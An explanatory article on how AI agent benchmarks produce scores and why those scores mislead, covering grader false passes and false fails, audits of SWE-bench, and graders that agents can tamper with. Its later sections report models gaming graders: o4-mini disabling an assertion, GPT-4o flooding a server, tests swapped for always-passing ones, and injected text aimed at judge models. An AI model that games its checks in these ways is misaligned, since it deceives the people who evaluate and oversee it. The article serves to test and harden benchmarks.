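# How evaluation setups make AI agent benchmark results misleading: grader errors, leaked answers and unmatched comparisons

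## How an agent benchmark produces a score

An agent benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring what an AI agent can do. An agent is a language model together with software that lets it act over many steps, such as running commands, editing files, clicking through a website or talking to a customer. Each task comes with a working environment and a program that checks the result, and the reported score is the percentage of attempts that pass the check. AI companies quote these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to track progress, but the model is only one of several things that determine the score.

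Most of the standard vocabulary appears in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A task is a single problem with defined inputs and a criterion of success. A trial is one attempt at a task, and the transcript is the full record of that attempt, including messages, tool calls and their results. The grader, usually code but sometimes a second language model, decides whether the attempt succeeded. The pass rate is the share of trials that the grader marks as solved.

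### Scaffold and evaluation harness

A language model by itself turns input into output. The scaffold is the software around the model that makes it an agent. It builds the prompts, provides the tools, runs the tool calls, handles errors and ends the run. Claude Code (from Anthropic) and Codex CLI (from OpenAI) are scaffolds. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives a longer list of what the scaffold controls, including what the model sees, where the agent stores its state and how it recovers from failures. The evaluation harness, by contrast, is part of the benchmark. It sets up the tasks, starts agents on them, enforces limits, grades the agents' work and records the results.

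Published work uses the word "harness" for both the evaluation harness and the scaffold. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, distinguishes them by what they wrap. An evaluation harness wraps an agent, while an agent harness, or scaffold, wraps a model. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) distinguishes them by their loops. The evaluation harness runs an outer loop over tasks and collects scores, while the scaffold runs an inner loop within one task, in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result.

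"Scaffold" is also ambiguous. The same article by de Macedo at one point calls the SWE-bench harness an "evaluation scaffold", while *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some authors reserve "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before the run and "harness" for the program that then executes it. Readers have to check which layer each word refers to in a given paper. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes a set-up for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in which Harbor is the evaluation harness and Terminus 2 is the scaffold.

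### One trial from start to finish

The most familiar kind of agent task is software repair, and *SWE-bench* established its standard form. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 93,000 past code changes from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss code. They kept the changes that resolved a reported problem (an "issue") and also changed the project's tests. From each change, they gave the tests to the grader and used the rest as the reference solution, the fix that the benchmark treats as correct. They then ran the tests before and after applying the reference solution and dropped every task in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

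One of them concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and appears in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) as an example of a good task. The issue reports that a function named kernS crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The agent has to find and fix the cause in a codebase of several hundred thousand lines.

The evaluation harness first builds a container, an isolated environment with its own files and fixed versions of all software packages. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* describes three layers: a base with the language and its tools, a layer with the packages the project needs, and a layer for the individual task. The container holds the SymPy code as it stood just before the historical fix.

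The scaffold then sends the model a first prompt containing the issue text, general instructions and a description of the tools. The model replies with, say, a shell command that searches for kernS. The scaffold runs the command in the container, appends the output to the conversation and calls the model again. Over the next turns the model may open the file, reproduce the crash, change a few lines and try the expression again. It can run the project's existing tests, but it has no access to the tests that will determine its grade. Scaffolds vary widely in size. The smallest that Barbaste and colleagues examined, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of Python and a single shell tool, whereas they counted 43 tools in Claude Code.

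In the small scaffold described in *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), a programmer's blog post, a trial ends when a command prints an agreed completion marter or when the trial reaches its limit on cost or steps. If the model's output has the wrong format or a command takes too long, the scaffold adds an error message to the conversation and continues. Whoever sets up the evaluation chooses the limits. EvalScope, an open-source evaluation toolkit, allows 250 steps by default on its agentic version of SWE-bench, while *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor, gave every model at most 50 turns. After the trial ends, the toolkit compares the edited files with the originals and saves the difference as a patch, a file that lists the lines added and removed.

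The SWE-bench grader works from that patch and not from the conversation. In the procedure of Jimenez and colleagues, it:

1. restores the code to its state before the fix and installs it,
2. adds the tests from the historical change,
3. applies the agent's patch, and if that fails, tries to mend the patch's formatting and applies it again,
4. runs the tests and reads the printed log to find out which ones passed.

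Two groups of tests determine the score. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference solution. For the SymPy task, one of them checks that kernS returns 2*x/(x-1). The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference solution, and are included to catch a repair that breaks something else. A typical task has around 50 of these. Every test in both groups must pass, and a test missing from the log counts as a failure. If the patch still does not apply, or the test command does not run, the trial scores zero.

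Finally, the evaluation harness stores the results. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, its harness keeps the applied patch, the test output, a log and a short report for each task, then sorts the tasks into groups that include resolved, unresolved, empty patch and error (no result at all). Only the resolved and unresolved tasks have been graded, so the pass rate depends on whether the other tasks are counted. If a run of 500 tasks ends with 400 resolved, 85 unresolved, 5 empty patches and 10 errors, the pass rate is 80 percent of all tasks, which is how SWE-bench defines its metric, but 82.5 percent of the graded ones. The number of tasks can also differ. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, uses the 484 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks that it could validate on its own machines, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

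Because a model's output varies from run to run, many evaluators run several trials per task and average the results. The same trials can also be used to estimate the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k trials, written pass@k, or in all k trials, written pass^k. If the agent solves a task with probability p on each independent trial, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. With p = 0.75 and k = 3, pass@k is about 98 percent and pass^k is about 42 percent.

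### The main benchmarks

Seven benchmarks come up again and again in the literature on evaluation errors. They differ in the environment and in what the grader inspects.

- SWE-bench Verified: 500 software-repair tasks, which OpenAI and the SWE-bench team selected after developers had screened 1,699 of the originals for clear descriptions and fair tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, as it explained in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and recommended SWE-bench Pro.
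- SWE-bench Pro: 1,865 larger repair and feature tasks from 41 code repositories, of which Deng and colleagues published 731 and kept the rest private.
- Terminal-Bench: command-line work such as compiling code, configuring systems or training a model. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution, as *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes.
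- tau-bench: customer service under a written policy, with a second model in the role of the customer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, grade it by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one. It has 165 tasks in two domains, by the count in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026).
- WebArena: 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of realistic websites, with programs that check whether the agent achieved the goal (*WebArena* (2023) introduced it).
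- OSWorld: 369 tasks on real desktop operating systems, where the agent uses mouse and keyboard. *OSWorld* (2024) supplies scripts that prepare each task and evaluate the result.
- Cybench: computer-security exercises of the capture-the-flag type, in which the agent must exploit a weakness to recover a secret string.

### Why this is not a question-and-answer test

In a question-and-answer test, a model responds to a prompt and a program compares the response with an answer key. SWE-bench originally worked in a similar way. Jimenez and colleagues used a search program to pick relevant files, put them into the prompt and took one patch from one reply. EvalScope still offers this single-turn mode, which uses a container only for grading. It also offers an agentic mode, in which the model gets only the issue text and has to explore the code in the container itself.

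The environment becomes part of solving the task because the output of each command informs the agent's next decision. A missing package, a slow machine or a leftover file can therefore lead two identical agents to take different steps. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) similarly argues that correctness for tau-bench-style agents has to depend on the state at the end of a run, because the agent and the environment together shape its course.

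The agent's behaviour also determines whether grading takes place and what is graded. In a multiple-choice exam, by contrast, the answers have no effect on the marking scheme. If the agent edits nothing, the patch is empty and SWE-bench runs no tests. Some benchmarks directly inspect the same environment the agent has been working in. OSWorld's scripts, for example, check files, application settings and database contents after the agent has finished with them. The agent's own report of success is no substitute for such a check. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

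### Task validity and outcome validity

A pass is evidence of an agent's ability only if two conditions hold. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls them task validity and outcome validity, and bases its Agentic Benchmark Checklist on them. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader passes the work if and only if the agent did the task.

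Each "if and only if" can fail in two ways, and the SymPy task illustrates all four. If the container held a later version of SymPy that included the repair, an agent could solve the task by copying the repair without understanding the bug. If the container lacked a package that SymPy needs to run, a capable agent might be unable to solve the task. Both are failures of task validity. The other two are grading failures. A test that checks only the expression from the issue would accept a patch that handles that expression but crashes on similar ones (a false pass). A test that required a particular error message not mentioned in the issue would reject good repairs (a false fail).

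Some faults could fall under either condition. When a test checks for something that the task description leaves out, one can fix either the test or the description. Deng and colleagues, for instance, dropped some tests that were too broad, but they also added to the task descriptions the names of functions and classes that the tests require. No real benchmark can fully meet the two conditions, since agents have abilities in degrees and solve the same task on some attempts and not on others. The conditions still help locate a fault, by separating cases where the agent passed without the skill from cases where the grader misjudged what it did.

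### What goes into a score

A pass rate therefore depends on at least eight inputs, and a difference in any of them can look like a difference in ability.

| Input | What it covers | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model, its version, its reasoning settings | Usually the difference that the reader wants to know about |
| Scaffold | Prompts, error handling, the rule for stopping | One scaffold recovers from a malformed command, another ends the trial |
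| Tools | Shell, file editor, search, web access | A good editing tool saves steps |
| Answers within reach | Solutions in the training data, or in files and web pages open during the trial | The agent recalls or copies a fix instead of working it out |
| Hardware | Processors, memory, network | A test suite finishes on one machine and runs out of memory on another |
| Time and token budget | Limits on minutes, steps, cost and the amount of text | A tight limit cuts off a slow trial that was going well |
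| Grader version | The tests, the code that reads their output, the list of tasks | A corrected test accepts work that the old one rejected |
| Chance | Random variation in the model's output and in the environment | The same agent passes a task once and fails it the next time |

Suppose one agent scores 62 percent and another 57. If the agents use different models but the same scaffold, machines, limits and grader, the five-point gap reflects the models, answers the models saw in training, or luck. If each company ran its own model in its own product, a difference in any row of the table could explain the gap.

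Benchmark operators handle differences between scaffolds in several ways. Deng and colleagues run every model in the same scaffold, with the same prompt and turn limit. The main SWE-bench Verified leaderboard mixes simple loops with systems that make several attempts and review them, so SWE-bench runs a separate "Bash Only" leaderboard for readers who want to compare the models themselves. Terminal-Bench lists each score under both the model and the scaffold that produced it. However, Epoch AI points out that some scaffolds on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard fix or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways that an outside evaluator can neither determine nor correct.

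## Grading rules that pass wrong work and fail right work

A grading program checks a proxy for task success, such as whether certain tests pass, whether the agent's reply contains a certain phrase, or whether a database ends in a certain state. When the proxy doesn't match the task, the grader passes wrong work or fails correct work, and the errors differ with the grading method. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten widely used agent benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in outcome validity, which is whether the grader's result reflects task success.

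### Tests that run the agent's code

SWE-bench takes its tests from past code changes. The programmers who wrote them wanted to check one particular fix and had no reason to anticipate every wrong one. In one task from Django, a web framework, the agent has to change how the software passes a database password to another program. The reference solution first converts the password to text, because the receiving function accepts nothing else. The original test only tries a password that is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed it.

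*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified and found that the original tests had passed many wrong patches. A language model wrote tests for the lines of code that a fix affects, then wrote wrong patches that still passed, and then wrote more tests to catch those patches. Of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, the new tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8 percent, and the agents' scores fell by 14.6 points on average. UTBoost, an earlier set of added tests, had lowered the same agents' scores by only 0.7 points, so any estimate of false passes depends on how thorough the added tests are. Harder tasks do not guarantee better tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, scores fell by 16.5 points on average.

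Passing tests is also a lower standard than the one programmers apply to each other's work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. As a control, the maintainers also reviewed human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate. Some patches were rejected for broken or missing functionality, so they were false passes. Others were rejected for style, which the tests were not meant to measure. The agents also had no chance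 to revise their work after feedback.

Some graders use randomised tests, or fuzz tests. In KernelBench, agents write kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. The grader runs the agent's kernel and a correct one on the same random arrays of numbers and compares the outputs. The numbers vary, but the arrays always have the same shape and memory layout, so a kernel that works only for that shape and layout passes. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a published set of kernels and found that the benchmark overstated their correctness by about 31 percentage points. The random values themselves can also fail to expose errors. For example, the function relu returns zero for every negative number, so a program that always returns zero will pass a relu test that uses only negative numbers.

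### String matching and final-state checks

The simplest grader for text output searches it for the expected answer. WebArena's string check passes any reply that contains the answer, even if the rest is irrelevant. WebArena's judging model also accepts an empty reply on tasks where the correct answer is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues estimate that such flaws overstate performance on WebArena by 1.4 to 5.2 points. In tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, 2 percent of the airline tasks and 3.6 percent of the retail tasks would pass an agent that recited the entire database.

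String matching also fails correct answers. In one task of ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data-analysis problems, the instruction asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that encodes chemical structure as text. The grader searches the list for drug names, so an agent that follows the instruction fails. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this as one of 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. Several rounds of expert review had missed all 12.

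Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for false fails in 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. They judged 10.7 percent to be false fails and attributed another 4.7 percent to broken tasks. WebArena had the highest rate of false fails, 5 out of 23, though that is a small sample. In one of them, a question about book recommendations called for five posts, and the agent had listed them correctly. The study can't show how often graders pass wrong work because it sampled only failures.

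Final-state checks avoid the problem of wording, but they can pass an agent that does nothing when the correct final state is the initial one. Some tau-bench customers ask for things the airline's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the grader checks that the database is unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 35 percent on the airline tasks.

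The successor, τ²-bench, still has this fault. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the official graders of six benchmarks with solutions built to be right or wrong. In τ²-bench, an idle agent earned full marks on 23 of 146 airline and banking tasks. On 33 others, the grader rejected an idle agent but caught, on average, only 53 percent of the solutions that skipped one required step or got one detail slightly wrong. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, one grader compares five totals from a table of transactions but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gave full marks to a table that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

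CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known vulnerabilities in web applications, had a check that could count a failed attack as a success. For attacks that make a database pause and infer its contents from the delay, the grader searched the database's log for the pause command, but a command could be logged without running. This inflated scores by 32.5 points. A second check tested whether anything had contacted a particular server, which the agent could reach directly without attacking the application. Success rates fell by 10 points after the researchers blocked direct access. They measured each fix separately and estimated that their revision removed an overestimate of 33 points.

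A grader can also fail to check the system's final state. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) reports that one tool in MedAgentBench, a clinical benchmark, returns a message that it has written data when it has written nothing, and the grader accepts that message as evidence. Graders that do check the final state may still reject correct work if they allow for too few correct outcomes. Dong and colleagues examined 57 recorded failures on OSWorld and found that 8 were valid solutions the grading scripts had not allowed for. They found no such errors among 24 failures on WorkArena, where the grader inspects specific records and fields in business software.

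### Judging models

A language model can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar words, which makes it attractive for grading open-ended work, but it also makes errors that fixed code does not. MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, uses a single model as a judge to compare answers with a list of facts. When Zhang and colleagues submitted the same 500 inputs twice, at the setting that should minimise random variation, the judge changed its verdict on 72. It also rejected 47 correct paraphrases of the reference answer. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5 percent off, yet it failed answers 4 percent off on 100 tasks and passed answers 6 percent off on 40.

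Accuracy also depends on what the judge has to assess. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compares four systems that judge work against a rubric, a list of separate criteria. On criteria about accounting logic, their error rates ranged from 10.9 to 23.9 percent. One of the systems judges each criterion in a separate model call, using the agent's transcript. Its error rates were highest on visual presentation (17.0 percent) and accounting logic (16.2 percent). Both depend on how the finished document turned out, which no single step in the transcript shows.

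### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered the 138 tasks (27.6 percent of the benchmark) that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked every problem an engineer raised. The reviewers found material flaws in the tests or task description for 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks.

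The most common flaw, in 35.5 percent of the 138 tasks, was a test that required a specific implementation detail. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named get_annotation. That name does not appear in the issue, so a correct repair that uses another name fails before any test can run. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered functionality that the description left out. One SymPy task describes a single problem with the function nthroot_mod, but the original code change fixed three problems and the tests check all of them. Another 5.1 percent had other faults.

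The 59.4 percent figure comes from a selected sample and is weak evidence about the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 138 tasks reviewed, or 16 percent of all 500, and nobody reviewed the other 362. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 kept failing, which are likely to include more false fails. This selection also hides false passes, since o3 would tend to pass tasks with lax tests. METR had its maintainers review a few patches that the grader had rejected, and they found valid ones for only 1 of 27 issues. That rate is much lower, but the 27 issues come from three projects and were not chosen for being hard.

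OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. In July 2026 it retracted the recommendation after a second audit, which OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. This one began with all 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews followed:

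- Investigator agents with access to each task's code and environment ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review counted 200 broken tasks, 27.4 percent of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own judgement before seeing the filter's analysis. They counted 249, or 34.1 percent.

OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken overall. There are four kinds of flaw: tests that enforce unstated details, prompts that omit requirements the hidden tests enforce, tests that cover too little of the requested feature, and prompts that point towards the wrong behaviour. Only tests that cover too little let incomplete work pass, and the two reviews disagreed most about this flaw. The engineers named it as the most common issue for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1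 percent. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so those may include more broken tasks.

The best models' pass rate on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80 percent of the benchmark must be passing at least a third of the broken tasks. The tests for those tasks could be lax, or the model could have guessed the unstated requirements correctly or memorised the fixes.

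Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, had already tried to measure both error rates of the SWE-bench Pro graders in May 2026. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reports that Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and used a model to judge whether the patches solved the problem. By VentureBeat's figures, SWE-bench Pro's graders accepted wrong patches 8.5 percent of the time and rejected correct ones 24 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 and 1.1 percent for DeepSWE. Datacurve's website gives slightly different rates for SWE-bench Pro, 8 percent false positives and 25 percent false negatives.

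Datacurve had an interest in that outcome, and its judge may make mistakes. In an independent test of DeepSWE, Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changes at a time from the reference solutions. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still received full marks. Both results can be true if agents rarely leave out the parts that the tests don't check. A near-zero grading error rate on one set of agents may therefore not hold for another.

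### Solutions that satisfy only the grader

In the cases so far, the agent may have made a mistake that the grader missed. An agent can also produce work that passes the check but ignores the task, which is a form of grader gaming. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a language model to search its old evaluation transcripts for such cases, and had people confirm the ones it reported.

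On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 tasks with patches that would clearly not work as real fixes. Some added special logic for the tested cases, and others removed existing safeguards. In one task, some overlapping keys and values triggered an assertion, a line that stops the program when a condition is false. The fix suggested in the issue was to remove the duplicates, but o4-mini disabled the assertion instead. CAISI found no such passes by the four other models it checked, although it may have missed some.

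In CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, an agent has to cause a specified effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive, by exploiting a particular vulnerability, but the grader checks only for the effect. GPT-4o took one server down by flooding it with data, without using the vulnerability. Several models from two companies found unintended ways to complete the same few tasks.

The five passes by o4-mini are about 1 percent of the tasks it attempted, whereas Yu and colleagues' stronger tests rejected about a fifth of all passing patches. Yu and colleagues read 100 of the rejected patches and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. The two studies cover different models and use different methods, but ordinary mistakes probably cause far more false passes on SWE-bench than evasion that looks deliberate.

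### How misgrading changes a comparison

Let p be the agent's true solve rate, a the false-pass rate (the share of wrong work that passes) and b the false-fail rate (the share of right work that fails). Then

observed pass rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If an agent gets a share p of tasks right, and the grader passes a share a of wrong work and fails a share b of right work, the agent's expected score is p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a. The first term is the right work that passes, and the second is the wrong work that passes. The formula can also be written as a + p(1 − a − b). If a and b are the same for two agents, subtracting one score from the other cancels the first a, and the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by (1 − a − b). Datacurve's figures for SWE-bench Pro, read as a = 0.085 and b = 0.24, give a factor of 0.675, so a true lead of 10 points would appear as 6.75. The better agent still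 has the higher expected score, but chance can more easily hide the smaller gap.

Unequal error rates can reverse the order. In this invented example, agent A is better by 5 points and scores more than 7 points lower:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True solve rate p | 60% | 55% |
| False-pass rate a | 2% | 15% |
| False-fail rate b | 20% | 10% |
| Right work that passes, p(1 − b) | 48.0% | 49.5% |
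| Wrong work that passes, (1 − p)a | 0.8% | 6.75% |
| Observed pass rate | 48.8% | 56.3% |

One grader can have different error rates for different agents, depending on what they submit. Agent A might write sound code that fails narrow tests because its structure differs from the reference solution. Agent B might write faulty patches that pass because they handle the example in the issue, though little else. The do-nothing agent is an extreme case. It presumably solves no tasks, so its 38 percent score on the airline tasks of tau-bench is the false-pass rate for empty work. An agent that wrongly changes a booking would fail many of the tasks that the do-nothing agent passes.

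When Yu and colleagues re-graded SWE-bench Verified with stronger tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, and it dropped from first place to fifth. The runner-up fell from 77.4 to 65.4 percent and took the lead. If the stronger tests are right and the old ones failed no correct patches, the old tests passed about 44 percent of the former leader's wrong patches and 35 percent of the runner-up's. These false-pass rates are much higher than the fifth of passing patches that turned out to be wrong, because they are calculated as a share of wrong patches rather than of passing patches.

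### Testing the grader

The cheapest test is to run each reference solution through its own grader. This requires no model, so Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, tested all 113 DeepSWE tasks in under an hour for less than a dollar. Every task failed at first because Kim's machine lacked a software component. Once it was installed, four reference solutions still failed. Zhang and colleagues also found four failures, plus three solutions whose results varied between runs. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) announced fixes to software dependencies and the removal of unstable tests, and reported that pass rates and model rankings stayed close to those of the first version.

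A reference solution that passes shows only that the grader accepts one right answer. Running an agent that does nothing checks whether the grader rejects wrong work, and would have exposed the fault in tau-bench before release. Zhang and colleagues add near-misses, which omit one step or change one value and should fail, and equivalents, which differ harmlessly from the reference and should pass. On τ²-bench, the graders for 89 of the 146 tasks scored all four kinds of trial solution correctly. Even those graders may be unsound, because agents will submit work that nobody thought to test.

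Stronger tests catch more wrong work, but without inspection they may also fail correct work. After generating their tests, Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 where the new tests required behaviour specific to the reference solution. They corrected these before reporting the results above.

In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask for evidence that a model used as a judge is accurate, consistent and in agreement with people. Dong and colleagues show one way to get it. They had two models label all 150 of their cases, then had two groups of people label 104 of them without seeing the models' answers or each other's. The 104 included every case on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed, since two models can make the same error. A study like this can estimate a and b separately if it includes passes as well as failures. If the estimates come from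 the agent being scored, solving the formula for p then gives its corrected score, (observed pass rate − a) / (1 − a − b).

Language models can also help find defects before any agent runs. Tu and colleagues give a model a task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment, and ask it to find contradictions among them. They tested this on 50 bioinformatics tasks that experts had already re-reviewed, 17 of which the experts had revised. Five models together identified 83.3 percent of the issues behind those revisions, for under 15 dollars. *AgentSuite* compares a task's parts in a similar way and reports close agreement with expert reviewers. Both methods are better suited to flagging possible defects than to confirming them, and Tu and colleagues leave the decision to experts.

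Finally, when an agent fails, developers can check the grader for defects before blaming the agent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a set of tasks about reviving old software and reports 28 defects in the graders. Of these, 24 caused false fails and 2 caused false passes, and the team that built the tasks had first blamed the model in all but one case. One useful sign of a defect was that several separately written solutions agreed with each other but contradicted the expected answer. The models might share a mistake, but the team recommends investigating the benchmark when this happens.

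## Graders that the agent can influence

A well-written test can still give a wrong result if the agent can change the test, the program that runs it or the file that holds the score. In computer security, a trust boundary separates what a system controls from what an outsider could have altered. The agent's files, programs and output lie outside that boundary, so a grader is less reliable the more its result depends on them.

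It is hard to keep a grader separate from the agent because the grader usually has to run the agent's code to find out whether it works. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Grades the Agent?* that this code can then report false results, edit the tests around it or interfere with the program that collects the output. Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs its tests in the same container the agent worked in. The SWE-bench harness starts a fresh container, but it applies the agent's patch there and reads the results from the log that the tests print.

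### SWE-Lancer

SWE-Lancer gives agents feature requests and bug reports, then grades them with end-to-end tests, which operate the finished application as a user would. Its designers chose these tests partly to make the benchmark harder to game, but stored them in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could list and replace the archive's files without the password. By swapping the real tests for ones that always pass, it could score 100 percent without completing any task.

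The archive let anyone overwrite its contents, so a stronger password would not have helped. Keeping the tests outside the agent's environment and copying them in from a trusted source after the agent has stopped would fix this. SWE-Lancer would still be vulnerable, because it grades on the machine the agent used, and the agent could have changed other programs that the tests rely on. The tests therefore also need to run on a fresh machine.

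### Eight classes of flaw

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews reported cases of grader gaming, sorts the underlying design mistakes into eight classes, and provides a checklist of repairs.

| Flaw class | Design mistake | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, or even a running program | Grade outside the agent's container |
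| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers on disk or at a public address | Keep answers and grading criteria out of the agent's environment |
| Running the agent's text as code | The grader executes part of what the agent submits, as AgentBench's database grader did | Read submissions as plain data and reject unexpected formats |
| Instructions to the judge | The agent's answer enters the judging model's prompt with nothing to separate it from the grading instructions | Mark off the agent's text and cross-check the verdict with fixed rules |
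| Weak string matching | A reply that lists many likely answers passes | Require exact or near-exact matches for short answers |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | The grader skips a check, or does not count its own crash as a failure | Confirm that every check runs, and try an agent that does nothing |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader accepts a result that the agent could have written, such as a score file in an open folder | Recompute the result where the agent has no access |
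| Excessive permissions | The agent has administrator rights or network access that the task does not require | Grant only what the task needs |

Graders with weak string matching or logic gaps also accept wrong answers from agents that aren't trying to exploit the grader, as happened in WebArena and tau-bench. Giving an agent excessive permissions rarely breaks a benchmark on its own, but it makes the other flaws easier to exploit.

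### The BenchJack audit

Wang and colleagues built a tool, BenchJack, that directs a coding agent to search for these flaws. The coding agent first maps how the benchmark grades and where data from the agent being tested enters the process. It then looks for each class of flaw and writes a program that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The program must start the evaluation in the official way and may use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run.

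The researchers audited ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, WebArena and OSWorld. They found 219 distinct flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine benchmarks without solving a task. On the tenth, AgentBench, whose tasks are more varied, they scored below 90 percent.

The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor measure of how exploitable it is. Most flaws affected either one task or every task, and a single flaw that affected every task was enough to break SWE-bench Verified. Its harness restores the test files that the historical change touched but leaves in place any new files from the agent's patch, including settings that can change the reported results. Zhu and colleagues had assessed SWE-bench Verified in 2025 and recorded no vulnerability in its implementation, so a clean manual review is weak evidence that a grader is secure.

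A second coding agent then patched the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when the researchers ran BenchJack again, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues blame design choices that a code patch cannot undo, such as running the agent and the grader in the same environment.

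They continued with the four more securely designed benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds of attack and repair, under 10 percent of the tasks were exploitable. BenchJack could no longer build a working exploit for any task in WebArena or OSWorld, but another attacker might still find one.

### The hacker-fixer loop

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. They told the models to find shortcuts but did not show them the grader's code. A judging model then reviewed the passes and found that the models had passed 323 tasks (16 percent) illegitimately. The researchers checked the first 49 of these by hand and found no false alarms.

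Two other papers give different counts of exploitable tasks. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), which describes the dataset from this work, lists 331 out of 1,860. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, give 409 out of 1,860, or 22 percent. All three works report 3,632 exploit transcripts, so the difference probably comes from how they counted tasks rather than from new attacks.

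Many tasks had more than one weakness. One task required the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. The grader relied on reports from the agent's own machine about what was installed and running. The models found three ways to falsify those reports, and patching one would have left the other two open.

The repair loop therefore repeats, with three agents:

1. The hacker tries to pass without doing the task. It can read the grader's code, which helps a weaker model find flaws that a stronger one might exploit later.
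2. The fixer changes the grader to reject the exploit.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the loop discards the fix.

On KernelBench, the loop cut the success rate of publicly documented attacks from 62 percent to zero. But in that experiment the researchers replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution, and the fixer blocked a standard way of writing kernels that the reference did not use. The final grader rejected every honest attempt until the researchers had the fixer relax two defences. After that, 98 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts passed, the same share as before hardening, and the attacks still failed.

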